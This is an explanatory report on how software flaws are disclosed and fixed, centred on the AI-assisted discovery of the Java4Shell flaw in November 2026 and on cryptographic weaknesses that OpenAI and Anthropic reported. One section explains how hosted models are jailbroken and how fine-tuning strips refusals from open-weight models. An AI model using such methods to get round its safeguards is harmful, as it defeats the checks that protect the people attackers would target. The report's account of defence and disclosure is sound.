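# The web security bug OpenAI reported in November 2026, and who will find the next one

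## How flaws in the web's shared software are found, reported and fixed

On 17 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged organisations to update Java, one of the world's most used programming languages, because of a flaw that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. Researchers at the security company Calif had found it with AI's help, as Greig (2026) reported in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*. In early December, ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) described flaws that the two companies' unreleased models had separately found in some of the mathematics that protects data online. Whether attackers will find the next flaw, using a Chinese AI model that anyone can download and run, depends largely on how people find and repair software flaws in general. Most of that practice is older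 than AI.

Almost nobody builds a website from scratch. The programmers of an online shop write the parts specific to that shop, and for nearly everything else they rely on software that other people wrote and many other sites use. The shop may run on Java or on PHP, an open-source language for websites and web applications. A compression library, ready-made code that programmers include in their own, shrinks the shop's pages before they travel to a visitor's browser. Cryptographic standards, published methods for scrambling data, keep the visitor's card number private as it travels to the shop.

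Sharing software saves a lot of work, but it also spreads mistakes. Unlike an error in the shop's own code, an error in the compression library endangers every site that includes it. A weakness in a cryptographic standard can be worse still, because even a program that follows the standard perfectly will have it. Owners often don't know which shared parts they have. In its notice about Java, CISA asked organisations to check for copies bundled inside other companies' products.

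### Vulnerabilities, exploits and scores

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that someone can exploit in a way that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. This means someone can use the flaw to read, change or shut down something without its owner's permission. A misplaced button, for example, is a bug but not a vulnerability.

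Suppose half a million websites use a compression library called Pleat, which a few volunteers maintain. A researcher notices that Pleat mishandles memory when it unpacks certain damaged files. That mistake is the vulnerability. At first she does not know whether it can do anything worse than crash the program. After two days of work, she can use it to make her own test server run a program of her choosing. She now has an exploit, a working way to use the vulnerability. This exploit allows remote code execution, which means running one's own program on someone else's computer over a network. Few effects are worse, because the intruder's program can usually read and change whatever the web server can.

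Building an exploit for a flaw can take longer than finding the flaw. According to Calif's account in Greig, its researcher spent twice as long building a first working exploit for the Java flaw as finding it.

Pleat's flaw is at this stage a zero-day, a vulnerability that someone knows about before a fix exists, so called because defenders have had zero days to install a repair. Nobody is harmed while only an honest researcher knows about the flaw. If a criminal finds it too, every copy of Pleat is open to attack, and the owners have no update to install.

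Once a flaw is public, people usually refer to it by its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue vulnerabilities, authorises organisations to assign these numbers, and many software makers number the flaws in their own products. The Java flaw is CVE-2026-114938. With a shared number, a hosting company, a government agency and a maker of security tools can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

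A Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. According to SecurityWeek, organisations can translate the number into low, medium, high or critical to decide what to repair first. Oracle, the company behind Java, gave the Java flaw 8.1, which counts as high. Pleat's flaw might get 9.8, which is critical. But this basic score leaves out how many people use the software, so a 9.8 in a program that forty people have installed is a smaller problem for the world than an 8.1 in Java.

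### From private report to installed fix

Pleat's researcher could publish what she knows, sell it or keep it to herself. Under the convention of coordinated disclosure, she tells the maintainers privately instead, and the details become public once a fix is ready. The *CVD Guide* from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains why. Somebody has to find the flaw, repair the code, distribute the repair and install it, and coordination is meant to do this with as little harm as possible.

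She writes to the maintainers on 2 March. Her report contains a summary of the flaw and a proof of concept, a demonstration just strong enough to show that the problem is real. A researcher may not know whom to write to, or may fear a lawsuit. In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies jointly recommend that websites carry a standard file with contact details for such reports, and that companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. When software found the flaw, the sender may add a check. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), for example, requires a security engineer to review the report before it goes out.

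The maintainers then confirm the report. CISA and its partners suggest replying within two or three business days. Pleat's volunteers answer on 4 March, reproduce the problem on their own machines and decide that a fix cannot wait for the next regular release. Security people call this sorting of reports triage, and it has become a bottleneck. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), which introduced a programme to help open-source projects with security, OpenAI acknowledged that many maintainers already had to sort more reports, more quickly, with no more time or resources.

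Sometimes the software's maker doesn't answer a researcher's report. The researcher can then ask a coordinator to contact the maker for her. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre starts planning for publication 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, unless it negotiates another date with the researcher. Such a deadline gives a slow company a reason to hurry, but it also means that a flaw can become public before it is fixed.

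Pleat's volunteer maintainers write the fix in private, because a draft on the project's public website would reveal the flaw. CISA and its partners advise showing the fix to the researcher, who can check that it works, and searching the rest of the code for mistakes of the same kind. The maintainers search Pleat's code and find one more.

They also have to decide whom to tell early. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends that a project set up an embargo list in advance. The people on the list learn of a flaw before the public and keep it secret until an agreed date, and they use that time to prepare. Zorz (2026), *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, gives the examples of a distributor adapting the fix to an older version of the software, a hosting provider testing a stopgap, and a security company writing filters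 to block malicious traffic before it reaches the application.

However, the agencies' guide warns that every person added to the list could leak the secret, and that every extra week gives somebody else time to find the same flaw. For example, Calif found one of two serious PHP flaws that became public in October 2026, and Zorz reports that another security company, Wiz, independently found both. Wiz reported the flaws so that they could be fixed, but someone less honest could have found them instead.

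On 14 April, 43 days after the first report, Pleat's maintainers release a corrected version together with an advisory, a public notice that explains the flaw and what to do about it. A good advisory lists the affected versions, the cause of the flaw, its CVE number and severity, and whether attackers are known to have used it. The fix and the advisory usually appear together, but CERT/CC notes that the advisory sometimes comes first. That can make sense when attackers already know about the flaw and owners need to protect themselves another way, such as by switching off the affected feature.

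Each copy of Pleat stays vulnerable until someone replaces it with the fixed version, which can take days or months. A large hosting company installs it on 16 April. A manufacturer of office printers, whose machines have a small built-in web server that includes Pleat, needs until June to prepare an update, and one law firm doesn't install that update on its printer until 20 August. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system. It is two days for the hosting company and 128 days for the law firm's printer.

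During the patch gap, the law firm is in more danger than it was before the fix came out. Suppose Pleat has 40,000 lines of code. Until 14 April, an attacker had to search all of them without knowing whether there was anything to find. The fix changes a dozen lines, and because Pleat is open source, anyone can see which. The attacker now knows that a serious flaw exists, roughly where it is and, from the advisory, what it can do. An attacker may be able to find a flaw from less than the full fix. Zorz quotes OpenAI's warning that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

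The agencies' guide advises against hiding a security fix in a routine update, because far fewer people install an update when they don't know that it fixes a security flaw. An attacker who reads the code may notice the change anyway. Maintainers therefore announce security fixes openly and hope that owners install them before attackers exploit the flaw. In the Java case, Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, described attempted attacks by 19 November, two days after CISA's notice, but no confirmed successes. Cisco, Red Hat and other companies were still working on fixes for their own products at the time.

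### Hosted models and open-weight models

To search a program for flaws with a language model, a person gives the model the program's code and asks where it may be unsafe. The model lists suspected flaws and explains each one. Some are real and others only sound plausible, so people still have to tell them apart. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security company that works with OpenAI, compares this burden to a firehose.

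A volunteer who wants to repair Pleat and a thief who wants to break into it can send a model the same request, word for word. Whether anyone can turn the thief away depends on where the model runs.

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers set by training. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send text to the model and get text back over the internet. The developer can therefore train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what goes in and out, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts, and reserve the most capable version for customers whose identity it has checked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the developer can also add protections or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. All of these measures can fail. People do persuade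 hosted models to answer requests they should refuse, and a banned user can try again under another name, but the developer can see these attempts and respond.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, commonly on a site such as Hugging Face. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and alter it. People often call this an "open model", but according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), it is usually not fully open-source because the training code and data remain private. That difference matters mostly to people who want to study or rebuild the model rather than just use it.

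Many open-weight models have safeguards too, and refuse harmful requests when first released. But the refusals are built into the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who downloads those numbers can change them. A short period of further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove the refusals. Filters that run alongside the model are even easier to remove, since the user can leave them switched off. Developers can try to make a model resist tampering, but enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so they can only hope to make the process laborious.

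The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a model's safeguards, and that the worry is about determined criminals. Those criminals don't need the skill themselves, because they can download one of the thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall them or monitor their use from a central point. Researchers are working on hidden marks that would let a developer recognise a model's output or trace an altered copy to its source, but these are harder to sustain once the weights are public. Developers can also look for indirect signs of misuse, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models. Legal terms offer limited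 help, because developers of widely used open models often choose permissive licences, which grant broad rights to use and modify the models and leave little room for restrictions.

Suppose the thief looks for Pleat's flaw in February, before the honest researcher finds it. If the thief uses a hosted model, requests that move from searching Pleat's code to building an exploit might set off an alarm, and the model's developer could close the account and warn Pleat's maintainers. If the thief runs an open-weight model on a private machine, nobody else is likely to notice anything until the attack.

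## The Java flaw disclosed on 17 November 2026

As far as anyone has reported, researchers had a working exploit for the Java flaw before any attacker did. Most people call the flaw (CVE-2026-114938) Java4Shell, the nickname Calif gave it. Calif told Oracle privately in October, Oracle released a fix on 17 November, and by early December nobody had confirmed a successful attack. But the mistake had already come to light in June, when a Java user complained publicly about the crashes it caused.

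### A mistake in a fast decoder

Websites often have to send binary data, such as a photo or a login token, through channels meant for text. Base64 is a common way to write such data as ordinary characters. The receiving program has to turn those characters back into the original data, and Java includes a standard decoder that does this.

A Java program runs inside a runtime, a layer of software between the program and the computer's processor. The most popular runtime is OpenJDK, which is free and open source, and many companies distribute their own versions of it. The runtime manages memory and checks how programs use it, which prevents them from writing data outside the space set aside for it, a very common mistake. But much of the runtime itself is in lower-level languages, which lack this protection. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) traces the flaw to one such part, a faster version of the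 Base64 decoder written by hand in the processor's own instructions.

When the fast decoder receives certain malformed text, it miscalculates a length and writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Java then rejects the text, but by then the decoder may have overwritten adjacent data, which is called memory corruption. Otto (2026) explained in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that the program usually just crashes. With more work, an attacker can read nearby memory, which may hold personal data or encryption keys, much as attackers could with the Heartbleed flaw of 2014. In the worst case, the attacker can run their own code on the machine from elsewhere (remote code execution) without a password.

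Calif complains that hardly anyone needed the fast decoder. It helps applications that decode enormous amounts of data, but every copy of the affected versions includes it, and a login page that decodes a few hundred characters gains almost nothing. Calif would like people to use AI to find and delete such code, though it admits that somebody still has to work out what can safely be removed.

### From the first crashes to a private report

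The flawed code reached Java 17, a widely used version, on 17 January 2023, according to *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026), a tracking page from GreyNoise, a company that watches the internet for attacks. The fix came three years and ten months later. That is not especially long, since the two PHP flaws that became public in October had gone undetected for more than a decade, and a flaw that Calif found earlier in 2026 in Squid, a program that relays web traffic, dated from 1997.

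The Java mistake was also noticed before it was disclosed. The fullest timeline is in CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026), a report from a company that makes software for detecting attacks. On 9 June 2026, after the mistake had gone unnoticed for nearly three and a half years, a user of Temurin, one of the free versions of Java, publicly reported unexplained crashes. On 8 September, someone with the username albertnetymk traced the root cause. Java's users lived with the reported crashes for five months before the disclosure on 17 November.

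A crash doesn't look like a break-in, though. As with Pleat, it takes extra work to learn whether the flaw behind a crash can do anything worse, and Calif showed that the Java flaw could.

Calif chose Java partly for publicity. After its PHP find, it noticed that many people had never heard of PHP, so it wanted a more familiar target. Its researcher Quang Luong searched OpenJDK's code with AI tools and, by Calif's account, found the flaw in an hour. The first working exploit took him two more hours. Calif says the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, cost less than $200 in total.

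News reports repeated these figures widely, but they all come from Calif, which benefits from an impressive story. Even if they are exactly right, they don't include Luong's pay or the years it takes to develop his skills. The $200 also seems to cover only those three hours, not the exploits that Calif later built for one product after another. The figures also leave out what Luong had learned from earlier work. By his own account, the discovery began a few months before, when he was working on an attack against a phone maker's software. He had almost written off one bug as unusable until he examined the runtime underneath and saw that he could use it, so he already knew that runtimes were worth examining when he came to Java's.

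Calif reported the flaw to Oracle on 24 October, and Oracle released a fix 24 days later. That was quick for software this widespread, and well within the 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows before publishing. According to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting, Calif worked with government agencies through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft helped to coordinate fixes. All of them had to keep the flaw secret, and there is no report of a leak.

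### The fix and the warnings

The week before the release, Oracle (2026) told customers to expect a security update on 17 November with 652 patches. It described this type of release as a smaller, more focused addition to its quarterly updates. Cerrudo (2026) noted in *Oracle's 652 Security Patches Target Java, Critical Flaws* that only 11 of the flaws were in Java. Oracle scored the severity of Java4Shell at 8.1, compared with 9.9 for the worst flaw in its database software and 9.8 for flaws in several other products. An administrator who installed the patches in order of score would therefore have reached Java4Shell rather late.

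The corrected versions of Java came out at 21:00 UTC. Calif's public explanation was online within 13 minutes, judging by the earliest copy in the Internet Archive. Attackers therefore had a detailed description of the flaw almost as soon as users could install the fix. Calif withheld its exploits for particular products, and Greig reported that Luong told users it would do so "until everyone has had a chance to upgrade". But by the next day, other people could obtain code that crashes a vulnerable copy of Java.

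CISA published its notice that evening and advised organisations to start with the systems that face the internet.

South Korea reacted most strongly. CP24's *AI discovered a critical flaw in a widely used programming language* (2026), a Reuters report, described an emergency meeting at the presidential office. On 18 November the science ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency told public institutions and companies to install the updates urgently. The flaw was a particular concern there because so many public systems use Java. The Korea Daily's *Java vulnerability* (2026) cites government statistics showing that 71.3% of South Korea's 15,618 public information systems used Java at the end of 2025, as did 89.1% of those in central government agencies. Hackers with suspected ties to North Korea had also recently tried to exploit the PHP flaw, soon after it became public, and a list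 of 216 servers they had targeted included 30 in South Korea.

Tencent Cloud, the Chinese technology company Tencent's cloud business, warned its customers the same day that attackers could steal sensitive information or take over their servers. Chinese companies had as much reason as others to want the flaw fixed because they run the same Java.

Other agencies were calmer. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre said it was looking into the flaw and saw no sign of imminent large-scale attacks. Britain's agency asked organisations to keep their systems up to date "during this unprecedented time".

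That remark may make more sense given the technical failures that week. Microsoft's email had gone down, a fault had stopped US air travel for hours, JPMorgan Chase had suffered a software problem, and Apple was restoring services after an internal update went wrong. Neither the authorities nor the companies linked these events to the newly announced Java flaw, CP24 reported, and Apple said that a cyberattack had not caused its outage. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the events were unrelated.

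### What an attack needs

The headline of Greig's article described a bug "touching most of the Fortune 500", the list of the largest American companies by revenue. Such headlines are based on the figure that about 90% of those companies use Java, which Calif included in its announcement with a link to IBM as the source. The number of companies an attacker could have broken into must be smaller than the number that use Java, because an attack works only under several conditions.

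The fast decoder runs only on processors that support a particular set of instructions, which means Intel's Xeon server chips from the Ice Lake generation onward and AMD's chips from Zen 4 onward. Computers with ARM processors, the other main family, are safe. The flaw affects Java 17.0.6 and later. Standard copies of Java 8 and Java 11, which many companies still run, don't have it, though Oracle lists one high-performance edition of Java 8 as affected. The attacker also has to get data to a Java program that will decode it, for example through a login form or a file upload.

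Suppose a bank has three Java programs. Its old payroll program runs on Java 8. Its staff wiki uses Java 21 on a server with an ARM processor. Its customer login system also uses Java 21, but on a recent Intel server rented from Amazon. Only the login system is vulnerable. The bank would count towards the 90% even if it ran only the payroll program.

Calif said it had achieved remote code execution without a password in six products in their default configuration. Two of them, Keycloak and PingFederate, manage logins for other programs. They may be the most damaging to lose, because an intruder who controls them may be able to get into those programs too. Jenkins and Artifactory help companies build and distribute their own software, which an intruder could tamper with before its release. Many companies use the other two, Jira and Confluence, to track projects and document how things work.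 Calif's attack also worked on five other products, including the search software Elasticsearch, but it needed a valid account.

The hardware condition also excludes fewer machines than one might expect. CrowdSec cites Red Hat's list of vulnerable cloud servers, which includes common types that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out. Many companies use such machines without considering which processor they have.

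A security researcher who goes by samczsun showed Calif that an attacker can also use the flaw to compromise a Java program that merely connects to a malicious server. But home users have little to fear, according to *Java4Shell* by Arntz (2026), who writes for the security company Malwarebytes and described the flaw as critical but narrow in reach. Few home computers run a Java server, and Oracle says attackers can't use the flaw through untrusted applets, the small Java programs that web pages once contained.

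The last condition is skill, or a substitute for it. Calif says there is no universal exploit. Each application uses the decoder and arranges its memory differently, so an attacker has to adapt an exploit that works against Jira before using it against Keycloak.

This difficulty explains much of the disagreement about how severe the flaw is. Oracle used CVSS version 3.1. Under that version, a flaw that lets an outsider without a password take complete control of a program typically scores 9.8 if the attack is easy and 8.1 if it is hard. Oracle rated the attack as hard. Calif used the newer version 4.0, which has a different formula, and scored the flaw 9.2, or critical.

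The difficulty of exploiting the flaw did not reassure everyone. Gal Elbaz, a co-founder of the company Oligo Security, told Otto that attackers would have to allow for the hardware, settings and behaviour of each application, but that these barriers were "clearly surmountable". A first exploit had taken only a few hours. In *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations*, Silverman (2026) interviewed John Walsh of the software company IGEL Technology, who worried that attackers could go straight for the systems behind a bank or hospital without first tricking an employee. Walsh was describing what a successful attack could do, not an attack that had happened.

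### Attempted attacks up to early December

Security researchers told Otto on the day of disclosure that real attacks were likely. At 00:35 UTC on 18 November, three and a half hours after the fix came out, GreyNoise had counted no attempts. By the next day, GreyNoise, Cloudflare and the security company watchTowr had reported the attempted attacks that Kovacs described.

The best figures for the following days come from CrowdSec, whose detection software runs on its users' servers and sends its detections back to the company. CrowdSec released a rule for spotting Java4Shell attacks about 14 hours after the fix, and about 15,000 copies of its software had installed the rule by 23 November. On 24 November, CrowdSec noticed a scanner, named after the flaw, that probed four machines, and it tightened the rule the same day. Between 25 and 29 November, the copies with the tightened rule, more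 than 16,000 of them by the end, reported one matching request, from a Microsoft address that CrowdSec considers safe.

CrowdSec's own tracker shows more activity in the same week, with around 100 internet addresses exploiting the flaw on 24 November and between 20 and 35 a day after that. The most likely explanation is that the tracker also counts traffic that only resembles an attack, which the improved rule was meant to exclude. CrowdSec used the improved rule to conclude that there was no mass exploitation.

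As of 27 November, Java4Shell wasn't in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. On 2 December, *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (Paganini, 2026) still listed checks for security teams to make, and named Jenkins and Confluence among the applications at risk.

This is good evidence that nobody was attacking servers in bulk, but much weaker evidence that nobody broke in anywhere. Companies like GreyNoise and CrowdSec mostly notice attackers who try the same thing on many machines, and Java4Shell doesn't suit that approach because each application needs its own exploit. Someone who had prepared an attack on one bank's login system would have no reason to try it on thousands of other systems first, and the break-in might not be discovered for months.

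### Who found it

People at Calif chose the target, ran the search and reported the flaw, using tools that OpenAI supplied. Some of the coverage credited AI with the discovery. CP24 reported in its headline that AI had discovered the flaw, and TechSpot wrote that an AI model had uncovered it. Because the model was OpenAI's, readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that OpenAI found the flaw.

Accounts agree that Luong found the flaw but differ on the second person Oracle thanked. Greig reported that Oracle credited Luong and Albert Yang, both of Calif. CrowdSec credits Luong with the discovery and Jenish Rakholiya with work on the exploits, and adds that Oracle also thanked albertnetymk, who had traced the cause of the crashes in September. The username suggests that albertnetymk is Albert Yang. If so, Yang may not have been part of Calif's search, and Oracle may have thanked two people who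 found the same mistake separately, Yang while tracing the Java crashes and Luong while looking for a security flaw.

It is also not entirely clear which model did what. According to Otto, Luong used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to TechSpot, Calif used GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained specially for security research. Both can be true, because a coding tool needs a model to run on. But OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, appeared on 5 November, twelve days after Calif reported the flaw to Oracle. Either Calif had early access, as companies that work closely with a developer often do, or it used another model for the search and GPT-6 Cyber for some of the later work.

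Antipov (2026) reported in *После PHP2Shell — Java4Shell*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had helped Calif's specialist make up for gaps in his technical knowledge.

Calif has a formal connection with OpenAI as a partner in Patch the Planet. OpenAI says Calif's role there includes helping to sort vulnerability reports. The partnership may be another reason why people confused the two companies, but Calif presents Java4Shell as its own discovery.

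Calif says that AI brings "the horsepower" and its researchers "the context", and calls the combination a centaur hacker, half human and half AI. The researchers decided to look at Java, worked out general strategies for attacking it, and built the pipelines, the automated steps that the AI agents would follow. They then set the agents to work on the first exploits. After that, Calif says, the agents built most of the exploits for other products almost by themselves.

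So the models needed the least help with adapting the attack to one application after another. Oracle rated the flaw as hard to exploit because attackers would have to do this work, which also made a wave of attacks seem unlikely. The work would be a much smaller obstacle for an attacker with a comparable model and strategies as good as Calif's.

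## The weaknesses in internet cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed

Calif found the Java flaw using OpenAI's tools. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a different discovery in a joint statement on their websites (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies, working separately, had been testing unreleased models when they found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect data online. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and that the public faced no immediate threat.

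Little else is public. The companies haven't named the affected methods, and they are deliberately withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the findings only weaken these methods or defeat them completely.

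It is also unclear whether both companies found the same weakness. If they did, two teams found it independently within months, and a third could do the same. If they found different ones, there may well be more to find.

### When the companies found the weaknesses

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the weaknesses in December but had found them earlier. They said only that they made the discoveries "in recent months". Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, gives a better clue to the timing. According to the sources, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for eavesdropping and code-breaking, had asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. Anthropic's had been on hold since October, Google's had almost stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused too. The NSA probably knew of a worrying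 result by October, though the sources didn't say which one.

The public learned of the discoveries on Wednesday 2 December, when the NSA told the operators of America's classified and military networks to speed up their move to newer cryptography. Its press release, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, mentioned "recent discoveries" by "frontier SI companies". SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's term for advanced AI. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, the NSA said the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the call to move faster the same day.

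Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto (2026), *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. British officials confirmed on 3 December that there was an undisclosed discovery. The *Financial Times* named OpenAI and Anthropic as the discoverers that week, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026), but neither company confirmed it until 5 December.

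### What the cryptography does for a web user

When a customer types her card number into an online shop, her browser and the shop's server share no secret, and everything they exchange passes through equipment owned by strangers. Public-key cryptography makes this safe. The shop has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key that anyone may see. Calculating the private key from the public one should take so long that nobody would ever finish. Most websites use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography for this, two families of methods based on different mathematical problems.

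The customer's browser uses public-key cryptography to check that it has reached the real shop. The shop's server presents a certificate, a digital document signed by a trusted organisation called a certificate authority. The browser and server also use public-key methods to agree on a temporary secret, then use it to scramble the card number and everything else they send.

If a thief could calculate private keys, both protections would fail. Someone who controlled a café's wifi could pose as the shop without the customer's browser showing a warning, and someone who had recorded her connection could read it. Software makers sign their updates in a similar way, so a criminal might be able to pass off malware as a genuine update. The White House's June memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), notes that Americans depend on encryption even to start their cars and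 pay for groceries. Bitcoin also depends on cryptography, and its price fell sharply after the NSA's warning.

The NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. This is a particular worry for data that may still be sensitive in twenty years, such as medical records or diplomats' messages.

### What outsiders have guessed

Much of the alarm came from the word "broken", which cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. They may call a method broken when someone finds an attack much faster than its designers thought possible, even if the attack is still impractical.

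If the best known attack on a method takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps, a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to complete it. An attack that took 2<sup>100</sup> steps would make the method about 270 million times weaker, and cryptographers might well call it broken, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years. With an attack of 2<sup>80</sup> steps, it would need two weeks. Nobody outside a small group knows where on this scale the new findings fall.

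The most widely cited guess is in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) by Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code of the programming language Go. The NSA had told operators to look out for certain methods, and he inferred from the list that the widely used elliptic-curve methods with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. He thought RSA might be fine for the time being.

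The list is thin evidence by itself. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) points out that the NSA usually recommends only one method from each broad family, so a method's absence doesn't mean it is insecure. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) note that the NSA didn't describe the listed methods as broken or weakened, and that none of them are on its approved list for national security systems anyway.

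Other hints support Valsorda's guess. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it understood that there had been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system, using ordinary rather than quantum computers, but that nobody had shared the discovery with it. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a source he considered reliable had told him that one 256-bit elliptic curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, which will force some websites to replace their certificates. Google probably wouldn't impose that work because of a rumour, but it didn't mention the discoveries and may have had other reasons.

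These hints make Valsorda's guess plausible, but the people behind them may have been reading one another, and no one known to have seen the findings has confirmed the guess.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he later retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) also rejects the word "cracked",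 but concludes that today's systems are less secure than people expected.

### The standards reported as unaffected

Replacements for RSA and elliptic curves already exist. Cryptographers have worried for years that quantum computers could one day solve the mathematical problems behind both, though none can yet. In preparation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on a secret, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

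OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses don't affect these standards. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it was confident in the standards. But as Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, NIST was apparently referring to research that Anthropic had published, not to the secret findings. The NSA's behaviour is better evidence, because it received the companies' reports and is telling the operators of America's most sensitive networks to adopt these standards.

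Anthropic's published research caused a good deal of confusion. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic released papers on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The papers describe a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, concluded that the attack would take far more computing power than known methods, which are already impractical. Anthropic said the work made it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. OpenAI and Anthropic later said that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to these papers.

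### Repairing a method and repairing a program

Oracle fixed the Java flaw by correcting the faulty code. A bank that installed the new version was safe from the flaw even if no one else had installed it, and its customers didn't have to do anything.

The owner of every program that uses a weak cryptographic method has to switch to another method, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The switch works only if the program at the other end of the connection can use the new method too. Suppose the online shop adopts a post-quantum method. A customer with an up-to-date phone benefits at once, but her father's ten-year-old tablet no longer gets updates and supports only the old method. The shop can keep supporting the old method, which leaves his connection exposed, or it can turn him away.

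The shop also can't use a post-quantum certificate until a certificate authority issues one and browsers accept it. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, hopes to begin offering them in early February 2027. Some equipment has its cryptography built into a chip, so its owner may have to buy a replacement. The US government has estimated that moving its own systems to post-quantum cryptography will cost $7.1 billion, excluding national security systems. The shop can't protect connections that someone has already recorded.

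This probably explains much of the secrecy. When a maintainer publishes a fix, attackers learn where to look, but users can install it within days. If the companies named the weak method now, attackers would learn where to look while much of the world still had years of work ahead.

Ma (2026) notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that governments and businesses have already been working for years on the move to cryptography that resists quantum attacks. In June, a presidential order set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the US government's most important systems. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, and Cloudflare has brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027.

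The NSA gave operators a list of tasks, which Otto (2026) summarises in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. They should record where they use public-key methods, modernise the systems that manage their certificates, decide what to do about equipment they can't update, and move to TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol that secures web connections. The NSA suggested that larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, may serve as a stopgap where operators can't yet adopt post-quantum ones. Under an existing rule, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

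NIST advised other organisations to start with their high-risk systems. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommended "a measured approach" for most users. Ordinary web users can do little except install updates, which is how browser and phone makers will add the new methods.

Replacing cryptography in a hurry is also risky, because an operator can accidentally shut down an important system. Soghoian compares the situation to the worldwide effort to prepare computers for the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

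### Who knows, and who decides

Researchers can report a coding error to the program's maintainers, but a mathematical method has no maintainer in that sense, and thousands of companies use it. OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when. Cloudflare received a briefing, but Mozilla had to work from second-hand information, even though its browser needs the same change as every other browser.

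The NSA's role is awkward because it both protects American systems and breaks other people's codes. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant AI-assisted code-breaking result and require security clearances for sensitive work. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding.

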